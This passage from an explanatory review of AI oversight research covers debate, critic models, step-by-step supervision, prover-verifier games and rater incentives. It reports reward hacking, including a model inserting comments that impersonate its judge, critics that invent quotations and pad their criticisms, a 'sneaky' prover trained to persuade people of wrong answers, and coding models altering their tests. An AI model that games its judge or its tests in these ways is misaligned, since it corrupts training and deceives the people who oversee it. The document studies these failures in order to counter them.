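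Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. *When does debate help a weak judge* originally reported that the judge's general ability did not predict where debate would help, but a June 2026 update attributes success to the judge being above a certain level of capability.

One criticism was enough, as further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. In the programming tasks, adding a second model to argue for its own answer did not help as much as adding a critic. The critic's independence may explain why it had a clearer effect than the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, in which one model listed reasons for and against every answer. The critic instead had to judge whether the given answer was wrong.

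Reducing approval of wrong answers by ten percentage points would improve the training signal, but it might not stop a model from bluffing. The invented rater in the earlier example approved 60% of polished wrong answers and 10% of admissions of ignorance. If a critic lowered the rater's approval of polished wrong answers to 50%, they would still be approved five times as often as admissions of ignorance.

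#### Rhetoric in debates

In a debate, an opponent can expose a bad argument, but style still affects who wins. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates between AI models about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges had not read the story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra material, or to keep returning to a point the judge had seen early on.

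These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which techniques worked. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. But training also reinforces whatever wins, so a model trained on such verdicts might learn similar techniques.

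Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the difference may come from the stories.

#### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on a judge's verdicts for a long time. *Reward hacking* means exploiting mistakes in the reward instead of doing the task better. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

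In the ordinary set-up, the judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. With debate, the same model also learned to act as a critic, reading the solution and arguing against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their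 statistics overstate how certain the two-point gain is. They consider the stable accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, so by the end of training it rarely conceded. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, and accuracy fell sharply. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this.

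In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable, because developers discard it after training and keep only the model's first answer. This is reasonable as long as correct solutions survive criticism more often than wrong ones. They worry more that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

Replies to the critic may matter more in training than in a single test. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and claim that the solution's author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the final accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found no benefit from replies, perhaps because their critics had not learned to mislead the judge.

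All these training results come from mathematics, where a criticism is either right or wrong. An AI judge may be worse at recognising false criticisms of an essay or a research plan.

### Judging each step

A rater who approves a final answer also rewards the steps behind it, including any mistakes that happened to cancel out. In *process supervision*, overseers judge each step, so training can reward sound reasoning and penalise the step where it goes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which judgments of steps were a better training signal than judgments of final answers.

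In their own study, three leading models wrote numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, 237 solutions in all. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning, and an overseer who checked only the final answer would have approved all 24.

Finding the faulty step is difficult even for experts. In a pilot, six annotators independently reviewed the same 18 solutions. The figures below show how often pairs of annotators agreed.

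| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the reasoning contained an error | 0.859 |
| Which step contained the first error | 0.434 |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 0.643 |

The pilot was small, but the main study found a similar pattern when it compared physicists with AI models that had debated each solution. The physicists and models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of cases. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices.

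If the first error is in step 6 but the rater marks step 7, training will reward the false step and may penalise a step that follows correctly from it. A developer could reduce this problem by training only on whether the rater found any error in the solution, which is the more reliable judgment, or by treating the steps next to the marked one as uncertain. Clearer rules may also help. The annotators disagreed most about reasoning in which a model tries an approach and then drops it, so Yeadon and colleagues decided to count a dropped approach as an error only if it includes a false claim.

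#### Many small checks

Dividing an argument into steps makes each judgment easier but creates more chances for error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this trade-off for a person who questions a model about a claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks.

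| Number of checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | Almost never | 67% |

Five checks work well here. With twenty, a reviewer rejects a third of true claims and gains very little extra protection, and fatigue makes long reviews even worse. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting one large check into small ones helps only if each small check is easier by enough to make up for dividing the reviewer's effort.

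Their guarantee also requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Choosing checks at random is one way to achieve this. For example, an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts can compare randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. Asking the model to explain itself does not meet this requirement, because the model may have a plausible reply to any question.

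Few explanations can be divided so neatly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Making a model write in numbered steps may not help either. When Kenton and colleagues tried this without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the required format distracted the model from the mathematics.

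### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train models to write reasoning that raters can follow more easily. Training only for correct answers can make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI found that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model heavily trained this way as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

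Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, addressed this with a contest between a large model, the *prover*, and a small one, the *verifier*. The method repeats two stages on school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convince it.

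Each round trains the verifier to reject the latest deceptive solutions. Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution, however persuasive. The helpful prover can then succeed only by writing solutions that the verifier can distinguish from persuasive wrong ones.

Although people took no part in the training, those judging solutions in limited time assessed the helpful prover's work more accurately over successive rounds. Making solutions clear to a small model had also made them clearer to people. But the human judges became worse at assessing the sneaky prover's solutions. Unlike the verifier, they had not been trained to catch subtle errors. A developer who uses this method therefore also creates a model that is better at misleading people, and must ensure that only the helpful role reaches users.

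Clarity also reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To reduce this loss, they divide the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to find right answers, and a *translator* then rewrites each solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer.

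In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A single model trained in the original way got 22.3%. Part of that gap may exist because Kim and Lee did not let the single model reason before writing its solution. They showed that the translator preserves accuracy, but they ran no test with people, so they have not shown that its solutions are easier for a rater to check.

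A translator could make the problem worse by turning the solver's mistakes into clear, convincing arguments. Kim and Lee therefore penalised it during training for unusually convincing translations of wrong answers. In ordinary use, the translator isn't given the right answer, so this helps only as far as it can tell which answers are wrong. Both versions of the method also need training problems with known answers, so their value for harder questions depends on whether the clear style carries over.

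### Changing the rater's situation

A rater may judge better with more time, better tools or a stronger reason to be accurate. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment did a practice round with immediate feedback, had to spend a minimum time on each speech, and earned 50 cents on top of $4.50 for a correct verdict. Rhetoric still influenced them, and their accuracy was not far from chance. These measures applied to everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. Wen and colleagues also paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts and let those who judged programs run their own tests, but training the model still increased the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted.

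#### Pay and feedback

A bonus works only if it is worth more to the rater than the effort of checking. Suppose that a check takes three minutes, which a rater values at $1. If 30% of answers are wrong and a check exposes 90% of errors, checking pays off once the bonus for a correct verdict exceeds 1 / (0.3 × 0.9), or about $3.70. However, the company can pay the bonus only where it knows the right answer. If it knows the answer for one item in ten, and raters cannot tell which, the bonus on those items has to exceed $37. The company pays the same amount in bonuses on average, but it also has to establish the right answers, and raters may not respond to a large, rare bonus as they would to a smaller, more frequent one with the same average value.

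Items with known answers can also be used to give raters feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, learning whether an advisor had been right mainly changed how much people trusted that advisor. Raters might learn more from being shown where a plausible argument went wrong. The examples would need to resemble the newest model's mistakes, because raters who have practised on obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

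#### Tools and routines

Critics can help human raters too. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the model sometimes invented flaws. Explanations are riskier. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing. In another study they cite, *cognitive forcing* reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did. Cognitive forcing keeps people from accepting an AI's answer too quickly, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

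Liu and colleagues suggest adapting checklists that have been proposed for courtrooms. A judge would have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict. Their data offer some support for directing judges' attention this way. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But the first group may have been more careful anyway, or may have judged stories with unusually clear physical evidence.

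Warnings about rhetoric might help if people can recognise it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But those 88 were less than a third of the participants, and they identified it only when asked after the verdict. Some may have noticed the manipulation because they already disagreed with that side.

### Tests and formal proofs

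When a machine can check an answer, the developer doesn't need a rating. Training can reward a final answer that matches a known one, a program that passes its tests, or a proof that passes a *proof assistant*, software that checks every logical step. A persuasive explanation alone then gets no reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, this kind of reward produced higher accuracy than an AI judge, with or without a critic.

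Machine checks miss faults they don't measure. A check on final answers alone would have rewarded all 24 of the physics solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and that a coding model may learn to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. Developers still need overseers to catch such behaviour, so machine checks reduce the number of judgments that people or AI judges have to make but don't eliminate them.

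The checks themselves may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from a prominent benchmark and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Critics can help improve tests as well as ratings. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programming tasks, the arguments exposed tests that did not match the written instructions. The researchers then used what they found to build a corrected set.

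#### Overseers with an answer key

Giving an overseer the right answer can help it catch wrong answers, but may not help it catch faulty reasoning that leads to a right one. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the answer key. The key raised their average accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%, on a measure that gives equal weight to faulty and sound solutions. With the key, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers, and the published figures imply that they also raised fewer false alarms about sound solutions. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, they caught 8 points fewer of the errors, though that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

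The researchers then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, they reported an error 58 points more often. In 83% of these new reports, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution, although every step was sound. The models evidently relied on whether the conclusion matched the key, and often faulted the reasoning accordingly.

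An answer key helps overseers reward right answers but can give a misleading impression of how well they check reasoning. Developers who want to reward sound reasoning should also test overseers without the key, and on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because the proof assistant checks the whole argument. But someone still has to translate the original claim into formal language, and Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim. The proof can then be valid even though the original claim is false, and a rater who cannot read the formal language can rely only on the model's explanation of what the theorem means.
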